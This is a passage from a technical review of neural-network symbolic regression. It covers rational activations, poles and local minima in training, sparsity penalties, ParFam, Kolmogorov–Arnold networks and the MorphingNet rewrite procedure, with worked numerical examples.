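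The experiments do not settle this either. Rational activations improved accuracy in most of Tang and Townsend's tests. But their plots of the trained activations in one image classifier showed that the inputs fell mostly where the curves were smooth and changed slowly. The network was not using its rational functions for corners or spikes, so the gain probably has another cause. The theorems also prove only that suitable coefficients exist, and Tang and Townsend found exact rational activations tricky to train because poles can appear in the process.

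### Getting the slope right as well

All these results concern the values of a function. When the formula is an equation of motion, giving the rate at which something changes, the function's slope matters too. For example, the population that grows at the rate rx(1 − x/K), with r = 0.5, returns to K after a small disturbance because the slope of the rate there is negative, at −0.5. If a network learns this rate plus a tiny ripple, 0.001 sin(1000(x − K)), its error never exceeds 0.001, but the ripple adds 1 to the slope at K, making it +0.5. Under the learned equation, a population slightly above or below K moves away from it and settles about 0.002 to one side. The forecast is nearly right, but anyone who analysed the formula would wrongly conclude that K is unstable and that there is another equilibrium on each side of it.

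Holler and Morina (2025), in *C1-approximation with rational functions and rational neural networks*, ask whether rational functions can approximate a function and its derivative at the same time. They list several uses for such a guarantee, including proving that a learned feedback rule will stabilise a system and that data determine a physical law uniquely.

The integral of a rational function may not be rational. The integral of 1/(1 + x²), for example, is the arctangent. So one can't always approximate the derivative first and then integrate, as one can with polynomials. Holler and Morina instead start from the square of ReLU, which is x² for positive x and zero otherwise. Its slope has a corner at zero but no jump, so a smooth function can follow it. They approximate the squared ReLU by (x² + x²s(x))/2, where s is Newman's switch. The switch is very steep near zero, but the factor x²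 keeps this steepness from causing a large error in the derivative. The error in the values shrinks like e^(−√n), as before, and the error in the slope shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. For polynomials, they derive an error of order 1/n.

From these pieces they build approximations to any function with slightly more than two continuous derivatives. The smoother the function, the faster the errors in both values and slopes fall as the network gets wider. The denominators need only even powers with positive coefficients, as in the four-factor formula for |x|, so they are positive everywhere. A network can therefore follow the rule that Morina and colleagues impose to avoid poles and still approximate slopes as well as values.

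The resulting formulas are very large. For a network with width of order N and d input variables, the degree of the whole fraction grows slightly faster than Nᵈ. With N = 10 and two variables, the degree is about 100, ignoring constant factors. A general polynomial of degree 100 in two variables has 5,151 coefficients, so a fraction of two such polynomials has 10,302.

Holler and Morina's result also covers ParFam, but their proof makes no use of its base functions. Because of the skip connection, ParFam's output layer can approximate the target by itself if its degree is high enough. For deeper symbolic networks, they choose rational layers that approximately undo the base functions, so that the inputs reach the last layer almost unchanged and that layer approximates the target. This requires base functions with smooth inverses, such as exp(x) − 1. Holler and Morina call this approach unsatisfactory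 and would prefer a proof that used the base functions. The current proof guarantees that a large enough symbolic network can fit a smooth law, but not that a sine or exponential in the law will appear in the formula.

### Which formulas a network can contain exactly

Take cos(√x), which ParFam cannot represent because it puts one base function inside another. For x between 0 and 1, the polynomial

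1 − x/2 + x²/24 − x³/720

is within 1/40,000 of it. This polynomial is well inside ParFam's limits, and it is short and tidy. But at x = 100 its value is about −1,021, while cos(√100) is about −0.84. The network can approximate the law closely on the data and still have no way of writing it down.

With four variables, three base functions and the four arithmetic operations, there are 2,660 expression trees that use two functions or operations in total. Only 36 of them apply one base function to another, since there are three choices for the outer function, three for the inner one and four for the variable. ParFam can represent the rest, which make up 98.6% of the trees of this size.

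For larger trees, Scholl and colleagues use an approximation in which each additional operation multiplies the share by 0.98. This gives their figures of 90% for five operations and 82% for ten, about the length of a typical Feynman equation. The approximation slightly understates ParFam's share, since applying their counting rules directly gives about 95% and 87%.

The share falls because a single nested pair anywhere in a tree excludes it, and a larger tree has more places for one. At thirty operations, the approximation gives only 54%. The result also depends heavily on the number of variables and base functions. With four variables and six base functions, the share at ten operations is 62%. With one variable and three base functions, it is 36%, because fewer variables mean fewer ways to combine things by arithmetic, so base functions make up more of the trees. The one-variable case is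 therefore the least favourable, although it is often the more relevant one for a simple law.

The count's assumption that the degrees are always high enough fails even for some short formulas, because the output layer in the main experiments stopped at degree four above the line and three below. The tree for x⁵ needs only four multiplications and counts as representable, but its degree is too high. So does the tree for

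a/b + b/c + c/d + d/a

The formula has seven operations, and its common denominator, abcd, has degree four. The count also assumes that the network has as many base-function units as a formula requires. The share must be lower under the actual limits, but Scholl and colleagues do not calculate by how much.

One of their own examples shows how awkward these limits can be. The formula m sin²(nθ/2)/sin²(θ/2), which describes the light from a row of n equal sources, has nine operations by their count and no nesting. But the first-power limit on base functions in the output layer rules out the squares. The formula still fits if someone rewrites it as

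m(1 − cos(nθ)) / (1 − cos θ)

and gives the network two cosine units. A few trees err in the other direction. The tree for √(exp(x)) counts as nested, but the function equals exp(x/2), which ParFam can represent. Whether a network contains a law can thus depend on how one writes the law, and a count of trees treats each way of writing it as a different formula.

The difference between approximating and representing also appears in benchmark results. Scholl and colleagues tested many symbolic regression programs on known equations, scoring how often each program fitted the data almost perfectly and how often it recovered the equation. Two programs based on genetic programming, MRGP and Operon, often found a very accurate formula that was not the right one. They were among the six best at fitting but well behind the five best at recovery.

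A rational network without a square root among its base functions could easily do the same. Given data from √x for x between 0.5 and 2, it could learn the nine-coefficient fraction from the third step of the ancient method, which is within 0.000003 of √x throughout that range. All nine coefficients are needed, so removing small terms would not simplify it. Most readers would not recognise it as a square root and would draw the wrong conclusion about large x, where the fraction grows in proportion to x but the square root grows more and more slowly.

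## Training: zero denominators, local minima and surplus terms

Even if a network can represent the right formula, training may not find it. A denominator can reach zero on the data, the search can stop at a poor set of coefficients, and terms that don't belong in the formula can remain after training. Researchers have remedies for all three problems, but most either rule out some formulas or slow training down.

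### What a pole does to gradient descent

Take a network with a single adjustable number, c:

f(x) = 1/(x − c)

Suppose we fit 1/(x − c) to six data points from the law 1/(x + 1), at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The right answer is c = −1, which puts the pole to the left of the data. If training reaches c = 2.99, the prediction at x = 3 is 100 instead of 0.25. The squared error there is about 10,000, and its gradient with respect to c is about two million. As the distance d between the pole and a data point shrinks, the squared error at that point grows like 1/d² and its gradient like 1/d³.

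The gradient, averaged over the six points, is about 330,000. With a step size of 0.001, the next step takes c to about −330. The curve is almost flat there, and each further step moves c by less than a hundred-millionth, so training has in effect ended.

Smaller steps avoid the jump, but they don't lead to −1 either. The error is infinite whenever c equals one of the data points, so small steps cannot move c past a data point. From c = 2.5, gradient descent settles at about 2.53, between the data points 2 and 3, with an average squared error of about 2. Each of the five gaps between data points contains at least one such local minimum. Gradient descent reaches −1 only if c starts below 0, and from any start above 5, c drifts upward forever.

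Careful starting values help, but *Padé Neurons for Efficient Neural Models* notes that gradient descent can still bring a denominator to zero during training. *Rational neural networks* starts every rational activation as a close copy of ReLU, which kept its networks from producing very large values. This works because ReLU is a sensible default for an activation, but a symbolic network has no such default because the researcher is still trying to find the function's shape.

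### Denominators that cannot be zero

The most direct remedy is to build the denominator so that it has no zeros. Gao and colleagues use units of the form

P(x) / (1 + Q(x)²)

where P and Q are polynomials. The denominator is at least 1 for every real x. They accept that a plain ratio would be more flexible, but a formula with a pole could divide by zero on new data. Their unit can represent any polynomial up to its degree limit, and also 1/(1 + x²), exactly.

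A ratio of polynomials P/D whose denominator D has no real zeros cannot represent 1/x exactly, even if all the data have positive x and are far from the pole. If P/D equalled 1/x on some interval, the polynomials xP and D would agree at infinitely many points and therefore everywhere. But at x = 0, xP is zero and D is not. For the same reason, no such ratio can equal a law whose denominator, after common factors are cancelled, is zero at some real input, however far that input is from the data.

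Ruling out poles excludes many physics formulas. Of the 15 Feynman equations that Scholl and colleagues picked at random, 11 have denominators that are zero for some values of the variables, including the law of gravitation and the ideal gas law solved for pressure. A pole-free rational layer can only approximate these, although Gao and colleagues have a second kind of unit that covers power laws and can represent 1/x.

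The approximation can be good. For example, x/(x² + 0.0001) is within 1% of 1/x for every x from 0.1 upwards. Near zero, though, it climbs from −50 at x = −0.01 to 50 at x = 0.01. Denominators without zeros prevent infinite values, but if the coefficients can be large, the curve can still be very steep and its gradients very large.

The positive denominators of Morina and colleagues are a wider class than 1 + Q², but a program needs a way to keep the coefficients inside that class during training. Holler and Morina's proofs use denominators with only even powers and non-negative coefficients. These are much easier to enforce, because the program only has to keep the constant positive and the other coefficients at or above zero. However, 1/(x² − 6x + 10), a smooth bump centred on x = 3, has a −6x term, so it fits this form only if its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by extra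 factors, which makes the formula much longer.

*Padé Neurons for Efficient Neural Models* blends each fraction with a similar one of lower degree, so that the new denominator is the sum of the squares of the two old ones. A quadratic over a quadratic becomes a quartic over a quartic without any additional coefficients. Doubling the degree is an advantage in image processing but a drawback for someone who wants a short formula. The method also works poorly with sparsity, because if training removes the highest term of a quadratic denominator, the two old denominators become identical and can both be zero at the same input.

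Another option is to put absolute values in the denominator, as in P/(1 + |Q|). *Padé Activation Units* introduced this form, and Tang and Townsend used it in their experiments. It loses fewer laws than 1 + Q². For positive pressures, Langmuir's law is exactly

(c₁/c₂)p / (1 + |p/c₂|)

and 10/(1 + |10x − 1|) equals 1/x for every x from 0.1 upwards. *Rational neural networks* objects that the absolute value makes the function non-smooth, since its slope can jump where Q changes sign, and that the gradient becomes expensive to compute. For a law in positive quantities, the reader can often drop the bars after training, because Q is positive wherever the law applies.

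### Poles outside the data

Two of the designs allow poles and try to limit the problems they cause. ParFam replaces any denominator smaller than 0.00001 in absolute value with 0.00001. This prevents division by zero and still allows formulas such as 1/x, but a numerator of 1 can still give a value of 100,000 near a pole. ParFam relies on its search method to get past these regions.

The division unit of Sahoo and colleagues returns a/b when b is above a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. Because that zero is constant, a data point with a denominator at or below θ adds nothing to the gradient of the fitting error and cannot cause an enormous step. A separate penalty, θ − b, pushes the denominator back up. The threshold starts at 1 and falls as 1/√(t + 1), where t is the number of passes through the data. It reaches 0.1 after 99 passes and 0.01 after 9,999. The high initial threshold does not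 permanently exclude small denominators, because the network can multiply a and b by the same number without changing a/b.

After every 50 passes, Sahoo and colleagues add a pass that uses no measurements. The program draws random inputs from the whole range where the formula might be used, including parts without data, and penalises forbidden denominators and implausibly large outputs. In their experiments the expected outputs lay between −3 and 3, and the penalty began at 10. This discourages the network from placing a pole just outside the data, where the fitting error would not reveal it. The user has to know the intended range in advance, and the formula can cover only one side of a pole.

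| Remedy | Can it equal 1/x on positive data? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + Q² | No | Excludes every law with a real pole |
| Any positive polynomial | No | Excludes the same laws, and is harder to enforce |
| Even powers, non-negative coefficients | No | Also makes off-centre bumps long |
| 1 + \|Q\| | Yes, down to a chosen distance from zero | Corners and a slower gradient |
| Floor of 0.00001 | Yes, above the floor | Leaves the walls in place |
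| Threshold that falls during training | Yes, above the final threshold | Needs the intended range, and covers one side of the pole |

Morina and colleagues need pole-free denominators for their proofs, and leave laws whose poles lie outside the data for later work. The last three remedies seem better suited to finding laws about pressures, masses and distances, which are never negative, because they at least keep the right formula among the candidates.

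### Why one descent is rarely enough

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a poor local minimum when there are no poles. Suppose the data come from sin(5x), measured densely between −π and π, and the network must find w in sin(wx). Gradient descent reaches w = 5 only if it starts between roughly 3.6 and 6.4. If it starts at 2.5, it stays near there, with a mean squared error of about 0.83, which is worse than the 0.5 from predicting zero everywhere. At the wrong frequency, the two waves are in step in some places and out of step in others, so a small change in w improves the fit at some points and worsens it at others.

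A real symbolic network has dozens or hundreds of coefficients, many of them inside a sine, an exponential or a denominator. Sahoo and colleagues handled this by training each network ten times from different random starting points. ParFam uses basin-hopping, which David Wales and Jonathan Doye introduced in 1997 to find the lowest-energy arrangements of clusters of up to 110 atoms. It works as follows:

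1. Start from some set of coefficients and descend to a nearby minimum. ParFam does this with BFGS, a method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the error surface curves and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent.
2. Change all the coefficients by random amounts.
3. Descend again from the new position.
4. If the new minimum is lower than the old one, move there. If it is higher by an amount Δ, move there anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a fixed number called the temperature. Otherwise go back to the old minimum. Then repeat from step 2.

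If T is 0.1, the search accepts a rise of 0.1 about 37% of the time and a rise of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some worse minima lets the search leave a region where every nearby minimum is poor. In the example with 1/(x − c), a jump from 2.53 to any negative number is enough, because every careful descent from a negative start ends at −1.

ParFam runs ten such rounds by default and allows up to 100 BFGS steps per coefficient in each descent. A network with 218 coefficients could take 21,800 steps in a single descent, which is practical only because the networks are small.

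Scholl and colleagues compared basin-hopping with four other methods. One restarted BFGS from random points, and another did the same with a version of BFGS that needs less memory. The other two were dual annealing, which accepts worse points less and less often as it runs, and differential evolution, which recombines a population of coefficient sets. They used seven random seeds and gave every method the right degrees and base functions in advance. Basin-hopping and restarted BFGS did about equally well, and both did better than the other three. Scholl and colleagues chose basin-hopping because its results depended less on the running time, but say restarted BFGS would have led to similar results. Trying many starting points therefore seems to matter more than the rule for accepting a jump.

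The comparison was small, and the task was easier than in practice because the right degrees were known. Scholl and colleagues still had to drop one of their 15 equations because the right network was too large to train. That equation, written over a common denominator, has a numerator of degree eight in six variables, and a general polynomial of that degree in six variables has 3,003 coefficients.

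### How large a network to train

Every additional degree or base function lets the network represent more formulas, but also makes the right one harder to find. With two inputs, adding a fourth base function increases ParFam's full network from 218 coefficients to 342. The larger network can represent every formula the smaller one can, so its best possible fit is at least as good, but the search has many more local minima to get stuck in. Scholl and colleagues warn that a network that is too large may fail to find even very simple functions.

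ParFam instead trains a series of smaller networks, starting with a polynomial, moving on to ratios of polynomials with increasing degrees, and then adding base functions, again from low degrees up. With one input variable, the series has about 500 networks. Scholl and colleagues compare this with a program that fits the constants of every possible formula up to a certain length, which means more than 100,000 formulas for similar base functions. That program took 33 hours of computing to find the formula for the bell curve, while ParFam took five minutes. This is only one formula, but it shows the benefit of letting one network represent many formulas.

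Even 500 networks take a long time to train, so DL-ParFam uses an opaque network to suggest the degrees and base functions. Scholl and colleagues made the training examples for this network by choosing degrees and base functions, giving each polynomial one to three non-zero coefficients, and calculating 200 data points from the resulting formula. They chose the non-zero terms so that a smaller network would not be enough, which gives each data set one correct label. Degrees and base functions are easier to predict than the formula itself. For example, x + y and y + x are different strings of symbols, but they need the same network.

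For a new data set, DL-ParFam tries the three networks that it rates most probable, along with the polynomial and rational ones, which are quick to check. It uses one round of basin-hopping instead of ten. On the benchmark equations, these changes cut the average time from about three and a half hours to four minutes, but the share of equations recovered fell from 55.6% to 45.9%. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to decide what to try next, recovered only 38.0% with up to 500 attempts and took about three hours. The opaque network that makes DL-ParFam's predictions took 93 hours to train, although researchers can reuse it for other problems with up to nine variables.

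### Right structure, wrong constants

A program that compares many structures can reject the right one because it has fitted the constants badly. In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in LLM-SR, a formula search program in which a language model proposes structures and a standard optimiser fits the constants. Across 129 problems, they refitted the formulas the program had discarded, this time more carefully. On average, 22% of them then did better than the formula the program had kept at the time, and in the worst case 66% did.

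They also collected 200 structures that had improved the score during real searches, and fitted each with four methods. They counted a structure as lost by a method if that method's error was much larger than the lowest of the four. BFGS lost 70% of the structures from a single start and 54.5% from several starts. Their own method, SAGE-Fit, lost 9.5% and took a median of 0.57 seconds per structure, compared with 0.37 seconds for BFGS with several starts. This measure only compares the methods with each other, so all four, including SAGE-Fit, may have missed better constants.

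SAGE-Fit first separates the constants that are easy to find from the difficult ones. In a·sin(bx + c), a linear calculation gives the best a once b and c are known, so the search only has to explore b and c. SAGE-Fit then picks starting points that give different predictions, because random starting points can have very different constants and still give the same function, as with sin(x) and sin(x + 2π). With the linear calculation but ordinary random starts, the method lost 15%, so most of the improvement over BFGS did not come from the choice of starting points.

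Wang and colleagues added SAGE-Fit to four existing search programs and kept the time limit the same. The share of correct structures rose in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the absolute numbers were small. In chemistry, for instance, the search program PySR went from one correct structure out of 36 to three.

The same error can occur with symbolic networks, because ParFam also evaluates each network in its series using whatever coefficients BFGS finds. The linear calculation could help there too. ParFam uses BFGS to find all 218 coefficients in the example above, but 126 of them are in the numerator of the output layer and are easy to find once the others are fixed.

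### Getting rid of surplus terms

A trained network usually fits the data with many more terms than the law contains. The L1 penalty reduces their number by pushing every coefficient toward zero with the same force, however small the coefficient is. A penalty on the squares pushes less as a coefficient shrinks, so it rarely brings one to zero. For the law y = 2x, with inputs whose average square is 1 and a penalty weight of λ, the best coefficient is 2 − λ/2. If the true coefficient were smaller than λ/2, the best value would be exactly zero. The penalty removes small terms, but it also makes the remaining coefficients slightly too small.

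Gradient steps overshoot zero and leave many coefficients tiny instead of zero, which is one reason Gao and colleagues use a second-order method. Sahoo and colleagues instead divide training into three phases. The first quarter has no penalty, because an early penalty can trap a weight at zero when it needs to change sign. The penalty then applies until training is 95% complete. In the last phase, the program removes the penalty, holds every weight smaller than 0.001 at exactly zero, and lets the others move to their best values, which also corrects the shrinking.

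Shrinking all the coefficients of a fraction by the same factor would lower the penalty without changing the fraction. ParFam prevents this by dividing the coefficients in the denominator by their Euclidean length. The penalty uses the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. After the division, this sum is 1 for a denominator with a single term, 1.41 for two equal terms and 2 for four, so shorter denominators get a smaller penalty. Dividing by the sum itself would make it 1 for every denominator, and the penalty would be the same for one term as for ten.

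The penalty can still be lower for the longer of two equivalent formulas, because it measures the size of the coefficients, not their number. The functions 1000·exp(−u) and exp(6.91 − u) are practically the same. The first has one term fewer, but the absolute values of its numerator coefficients add up to 1,001, against 8.91 for the second. Scholl and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not reliably give shorter formulas. With λ at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, the complexity of ParFam's formulas was 227, 131 and 243. They suggest that the L1 penalty is only a rough substitute for counting terms, and that changing λ can also change which network in the series fits best. The share of equations recovered stayed between 50% and 56%, so the choice of λ mattered little for finding the law.

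After the search, ParFam removes surplus terms. It sets every coefficient smaller than 0.00001 to zero and refits the rest, then raises the cut-off in stages to 0.01, refitting each time. Because the cut-off rises gradually, the remaining coefficients can adjust for the terms that have been removed. Scholl and colleagues call this step crucial. But a fixed cut-off makes the result depend on the units. A slope of 0.005 per millimetre is below the final cut-off, while the same slope written as 5 per metre is far above it. The data therefore need sensible scaling before training.

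Sparsity is also an imperfect guide for choosing among trained networks. Sahoo and colleagues normally choose the network that best balances low error on held-out data with a small number of active units. But when they had about 40 measurements from outside the training range, the choice was more reliable if they ignored the number of units. They suspect that a longer but equivalent form of the law, for example one obtained through a trigonometric identity, may be easier to learn.

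### Why normalisation gets in the way

Training can also slow when two sets of coefficients give the same function, because the error is the same for both and the gradient gives no direction between them. Tang and Townsend found an example in ordinary networks with rational activations. Such networks often have normalisation layers, which bring the signals to a standard average and spread and then apply a trainable scale and shift. If training doubles that scale, it can cancel the effect exactly by halving the activation's coefficient for x, dividing the coefficient for x² by four, and so on. A fixed activation such as ReLU has no trainable coefficients that could cancel the change.

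They also point to noise from batch normalisation, which calculates the average and spread from a small random sample of the data, so the same input gives slightly different signals each time. A rational activation with a fifth power in its numerator magnifies these differences, since a signal 10% larger has a fifth power 61% larger.

In Tang and Townsend's image classifiers, adding GroupNorm, a type of normalisation, lowered the accuracy of the rational networks in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. With fixed activations, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.1. The rational version of a transformer reached 61.2% without normalisation and 58.4% with it, while the versions with fixed activations failed to train without it. But they report that removing normalisation made training worse in some other cases. Both types of normalisation in these tests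 work on one image at a time, so the results do not test the explanation about noise in batches.

Symbolic networks are usually too small to need normalisation layers, but some have the same redundancy. In the network of Gao and colleagues, a trainable weighted sum feeds each rational unit, so a change in the unit's coefficients can cancel a change in the weights. Their L1 penalty applies to both, so versions of the network that compute the same function no longer have the same loss, and training is pushed towards one of them.

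## Learning the base functions and shortening the trained formula

A network like EQL or ParFam can contain only the base functions a researcher chose before training. If the law contains a different function, the network can at best approximate the law. Programs that search for formulas have the same weakness, and Gao and colleagues give two examples. The exact solution of the Colebrook equation, which engineers use for friction in pipes, contains the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·eʷ. A genetic search without W among its base functions returned approximations built from logarithms. In the other example, a neural network that writes out formulas received data from a Bessel function, one of a family that describes the vibrations of a drumhead. It returned the simpler formula that the function approaches for large inputs.

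Benchmarks tend to hide this problem. SRBench, the standard benchmark for symbolic regression, gives every program the functions needed to write its known equations, but a researcher looking for an unknown law isn't told which functions it needs.

### Splines in place of a list

In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let training determine the shape of every function. Each connection between two units in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has its own trainable function of one variable, and the units only add up their inputs. The network is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from additions and continuous functions of one variable. These one-variable functions can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues use more layers and rely on most scientific laws being smooth.

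The function on a connection is

φ(x) = w₁ · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w₂ · (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …)

Each B is a fixed bump that is non-zero over only a few neighbouring intervals, so changing its coefficient c changes the curve only there. The weighted sum of the bumps is a spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces. A spline with G intervals has G + 3 coefficients.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on exp(sin(πx) + y²). They train a network with five hidden units under a sparsity penalty, then prune it to one hidden unit and three curves, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. A user who recognises these shapes can replace each curve with c·f(ax + b) + d, where f is the matching function. Training the constants further gives exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

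Unless the splines are replaced with named functions, the formula is far too long to read. The network with five hidden units has 15 splines and was most accurate with about 50 intervals in each, or about 800 coefficients in total. At the same resolution, even the pruned network has 159 coefficients, although the law it represents has only one unusual constant, π. Making a spline more accurate requires more intervals, which makes the formula longer. Splines can fit functions missing from the list of candidates, such as a Bessel function, but they don't identify the function for the reader.

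Another difficulty is that KANs combine variables only by adding them. A KAN trained on xy learned to compute ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which equals xy but is hard to recognise from the curves. *KAN 2.0* (2024) therefore adds units that multiply.

### Putting names to the curves

Replacing splines with named functions works well in the demonstration, but many trained splines don't resemble any named function. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) trained a KAN on sin(x)/x. Its predictions were accurate, but none of its active curves was close to a short expression.

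They then measured how often named functions could match the curves on four real datasets, on aircraft-wing noise, concrete, a power plant and superconductors. A curve passed if one named function, shifted and scaled, matched it with an error of at most 1% of the curve's spread. The median share of active curves that passed was 10.5% for the wing noise and zero for the other three. With a tolerance of 10% and up to three named functions per curve, the shares rose to between 34% and 83%.

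Bagrow and Bongard address this by including named functions in training. Each connection has a set of candidate terms, such as sin x, 1/x and, as a fallback, a whole spline, and a trainable gate can shut off any of them. Under the strict test, the shares rose to between 19% and 78%, and accuracy changed little. The test favours this design somewhat, because the candidate terms overlap with the functions that count as a match. Bagrow and Bongard also warn that a network can be cumbersome to read as a whole even when every curve in it has a short name.

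Matching each curve separately also ignores the rest of the network. Over a limited range, several named functions may fit the same spline almost equally well, and a small error in an early layer changes the inputs of every later one. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, instead try each of 25 functions inside the full network, retrain briefly, and keep the one that gives the lowest overall error. They tested ten physics equations under varying training settings. For one equation, the median error fell from 0.099 to 0.00025. Methods of this kind had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, replacing the splines with another kind of smooth curve and matching each curve separately was enough. Trying functions inside the full network takes a lot of computation, up to 2,500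 training steps for every connection.

A network can learn a curve correctly even when the curve is not on the list of candidate functions. In *KAN 2.0*, a network learned the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle, (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1, but the matching step failed because it tried only simple functions. The researchers had to guess that the formula began by squaring v and train another small network for the rest.

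### Units that change shape

MorphingNet, which Gao and colleagues published in October 2026, also learns the shape of each function, but its units are short closed-form formulas instead of splines. A network can use pole-free rational units of the form P(z)/(1 + Q(z)²), which have eight coefficients each when P and Q are cubic.

The alternative is a complex exponential-logarithm unit:

L(z) = ln(1 + βz)/β

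J(z) = (e^((α + iω)L(z)) − 1) / (α + iω)

Here i is the square root of −1, and training adjusts α, ω and β. The unit outputs the real and imaginary parts of J as two real numbers. When β is zero, L(z) is z.

Suppose α is 1 and the other two parameters are zero. The unit then computes eᶻ − 1. Raising ω makes the curve oscillate, because e^(iωz) equals cos ωz + i sin ωz. Lowering α to zero removes the exponential growth and leaves two pure waves, sin(ωz)/ω and (1 − cos ωz)/ω. If ω then returns to zero while α and β move away from it, the result is a power law, since e^(α ln(1 + βz)/β) is the same as (1 + βz)^(α/β). Some settings are:

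| α | ω | β | What the unit computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | eᶻ − 1 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 0 | a wave that fades as z grows |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | sin(3z)/3 and (1 − cos 3z)/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2(√(1 + z) − 1) |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | z/(1 + z) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ln(1 + z) |

All these changes are gradual. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α + iω keeps J finite as both parameters approach zero, where J becomes L. Gradient-based training can therefore turn an exponential into a sine, whereas a program that picks functions from a list has to replace one with the other. The row with z/(1 + z) is Langmuir's law with z = p/c₂, so the complex unit can represent exactly a law that the rational unit can only approximate.

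The logarithm requires 1 + βz to be positive. The program checks this at the training points and at 256 other points in the input range, but 1 + βz could still be zero or negative elsewhere. On SRBench, about 3% of the formulas with complex units had no finite value at some test points.

The complex unit in effect covers a short list of base functions and can change continuously from one to another. The list doesn't include the Bessel functions or Lambert's W, but a network can approximate them closely over a limited range by combining several units.

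Each unit takes a single number, z, a weighted sum of the inputs and the outputs of all earlier layers. Gao and colleagues call this a projection, and it lets one unit compute functions such as sin(x₁ + x₂). The network also has product ports, which each multiply two such sums. EQL already had weighted sums and multiplication, so the main change is that training now shapes the functions too.

### Training to exact zeros

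Gao and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on the law y = 2 sin(x₁)x₂ + 1. The program first trains a network with one layer of units. That network cannot multiply the output of a unit by x₂, so its error stays too high, and the program moves on to two layers, each with six units and two product ports. In the first layer, one unit learns a curve close to sin x₁. In the second, a product port multiplies that unit's output by x₂, and the final weighted sum doubles the product and adds 1.

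The other five units in the first layer have to be removed, so the training loss includes a group penalty as well as the usual L1 penalty. For each unit, the group penalty is proportional to the Euclidean norm of its outgoing weights, and it can push all of them to zero together. The program then deletes the unit, because nothing uses its output. Training starts without penalties, as in EQL with division, and adds them after 200 steps.

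Each training step uses a proximal version of the Levenberg–Marquardt method. The program approximates the network as a linear function of its coefficients, which makes the squared error a quadratic function whose minimum it can calculate. A damping term keeps the step short enough for the approximation to hold. "Proximal" means that the step accounts for the penalties' sharp corner at zero instead of only following their slope.

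For a single coefficient w with an error of ½(w − 0.3)² and a penalty of 0.5|w|, the sum of the two is smallest at exactly w = 0, because raising w slightly above zero reduces the error at a rate of 0.3 but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.5. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 keeps moving w between about −0.02 and 0.08 and never converges to zero. The proximal rule starts from the value that minimizes the error, 0.3, and moves it towards zero by 0.5, stopping if it reaches zero. With many coefficients, the program alternates between solving for the minimum of the quadratic error and applying this rule until the two results match. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of coefficients, which is manageable because these networks have between about a hundred and two thousand.

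### Pruning at 31 levels

Some unnecessary coefficients remain as small numbers. In the example, the unit that computes the sine may also keep a small weight on x₂. Such a weight can be noise in one problem and part of the law in another, so Gao and colleagues prune at many levels. They combine eight thresholds for single coefficients with four for whole units. One of the 32 pairs sets both thresholds to zero and removes nothing, which leaves 31 pruned networks. The program retrains each of these without penalties. The thresholds are fractions of the largest comparable value, and the program scales all inputs to run from −1 to 1, so the data's units of measurement matter less than with ParFam's fixed cut-off.

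The program then compares the candidates on data set aside for this. It treats errors within 10% of the lowest as equal, and on data without noise it also treats all errors below 0.00001 as equal. From the tied candidates, it drops any that another candidate beats on both length and error, then picks the one with the fewest operations. If several have equally few operations, it picks the one with the fewest constants. In the example, the versions with and without the small weight on x₂ tie, so the program picks the shorter one. It never trains the three-layer network, because two layers were enough.

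Noise makes the 10% margin too wide. If the noise contributes an error of 0.1 and the best candidate has a total error of 0.1005, that candidate is about 0.01 from the true law. A candidate with a total error 10% higher is nearly five times as far away. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the noise and apply the margin to the error that remains after removing it. With this change, rational units fitted 70% of problems almost perfectly at the highest noise level in SRBench, up from 33%.

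### Rewriting the trained formula

With a complex unit, the example is already nearly in its final form. A rational unit can only approximate the sine. For instance,

(z − 0.117z³) / (1 + 0.05z²)

is within about 0.0005 of sin z between −1 and 1, and a trained unit can use its other coefficients to get closer. Such a ratio is accurate and closed-form, but few readers would recognise a sine in it. Larger networks may also spread one function over several units.

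Gao and colleagues shorten the formula in a separate step, structure recovery, which uses a list of familiar functions. The list includes the sine, exponential, logarithm, square root, tanh, powers and a damped wave, and users can add others. The program tries six kinds of rewrite:

| Rewrite | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Replaces one unit with a listed function and a linear term | the ratio above becomes A sin(az + b) + γz + d |
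| Merge | Combines terms that depend on the same weighted sum | several ratios in z become one sine |
| Quadratic | Writes a group of products with as few products as possible | uv + uw becomes u(v + w) |
| Delete | Drops unneeded terms and absorbs linear ones | uv + 3u becomes u(v + 3) |
| Swap | Exchanges one listed function for another if this halves the error | tanh becomes exp |
| Template | Tries a sum or product of two one-variable functions if the output varies in only two directions | the formula becomes g(z₁)h(z₂) |

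In the example, the Unit rewrite produces A sin(az + b) + γz + d. Refitting all the constants together makes γ and d negligible. The Delete rewrite then removes them, and the formula becomes 2 sin(x₁)x₂ + 1.

The program accepts a rewrite only if it shortens the formula and keeps the error on the selection data at or below 1.1 times the error of the original trained formula, or 0.00001 if that is larger. Because this limit is based on the original formula, errors cannot build up over successive rewrites. If each rewrite could instead add 10% to the error of the one before, ten rewrites could multiply the error by 2.6.

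A genetic program uses its list of functions to search for a formula that fits, whereas structure recovery starts with a formula that already fits and only shortens it. In structure recovery, a missing function therefore makes the result longer or harder to recognise, but cannot raise the error on the selection data above the bound.

### How often the original formula came back

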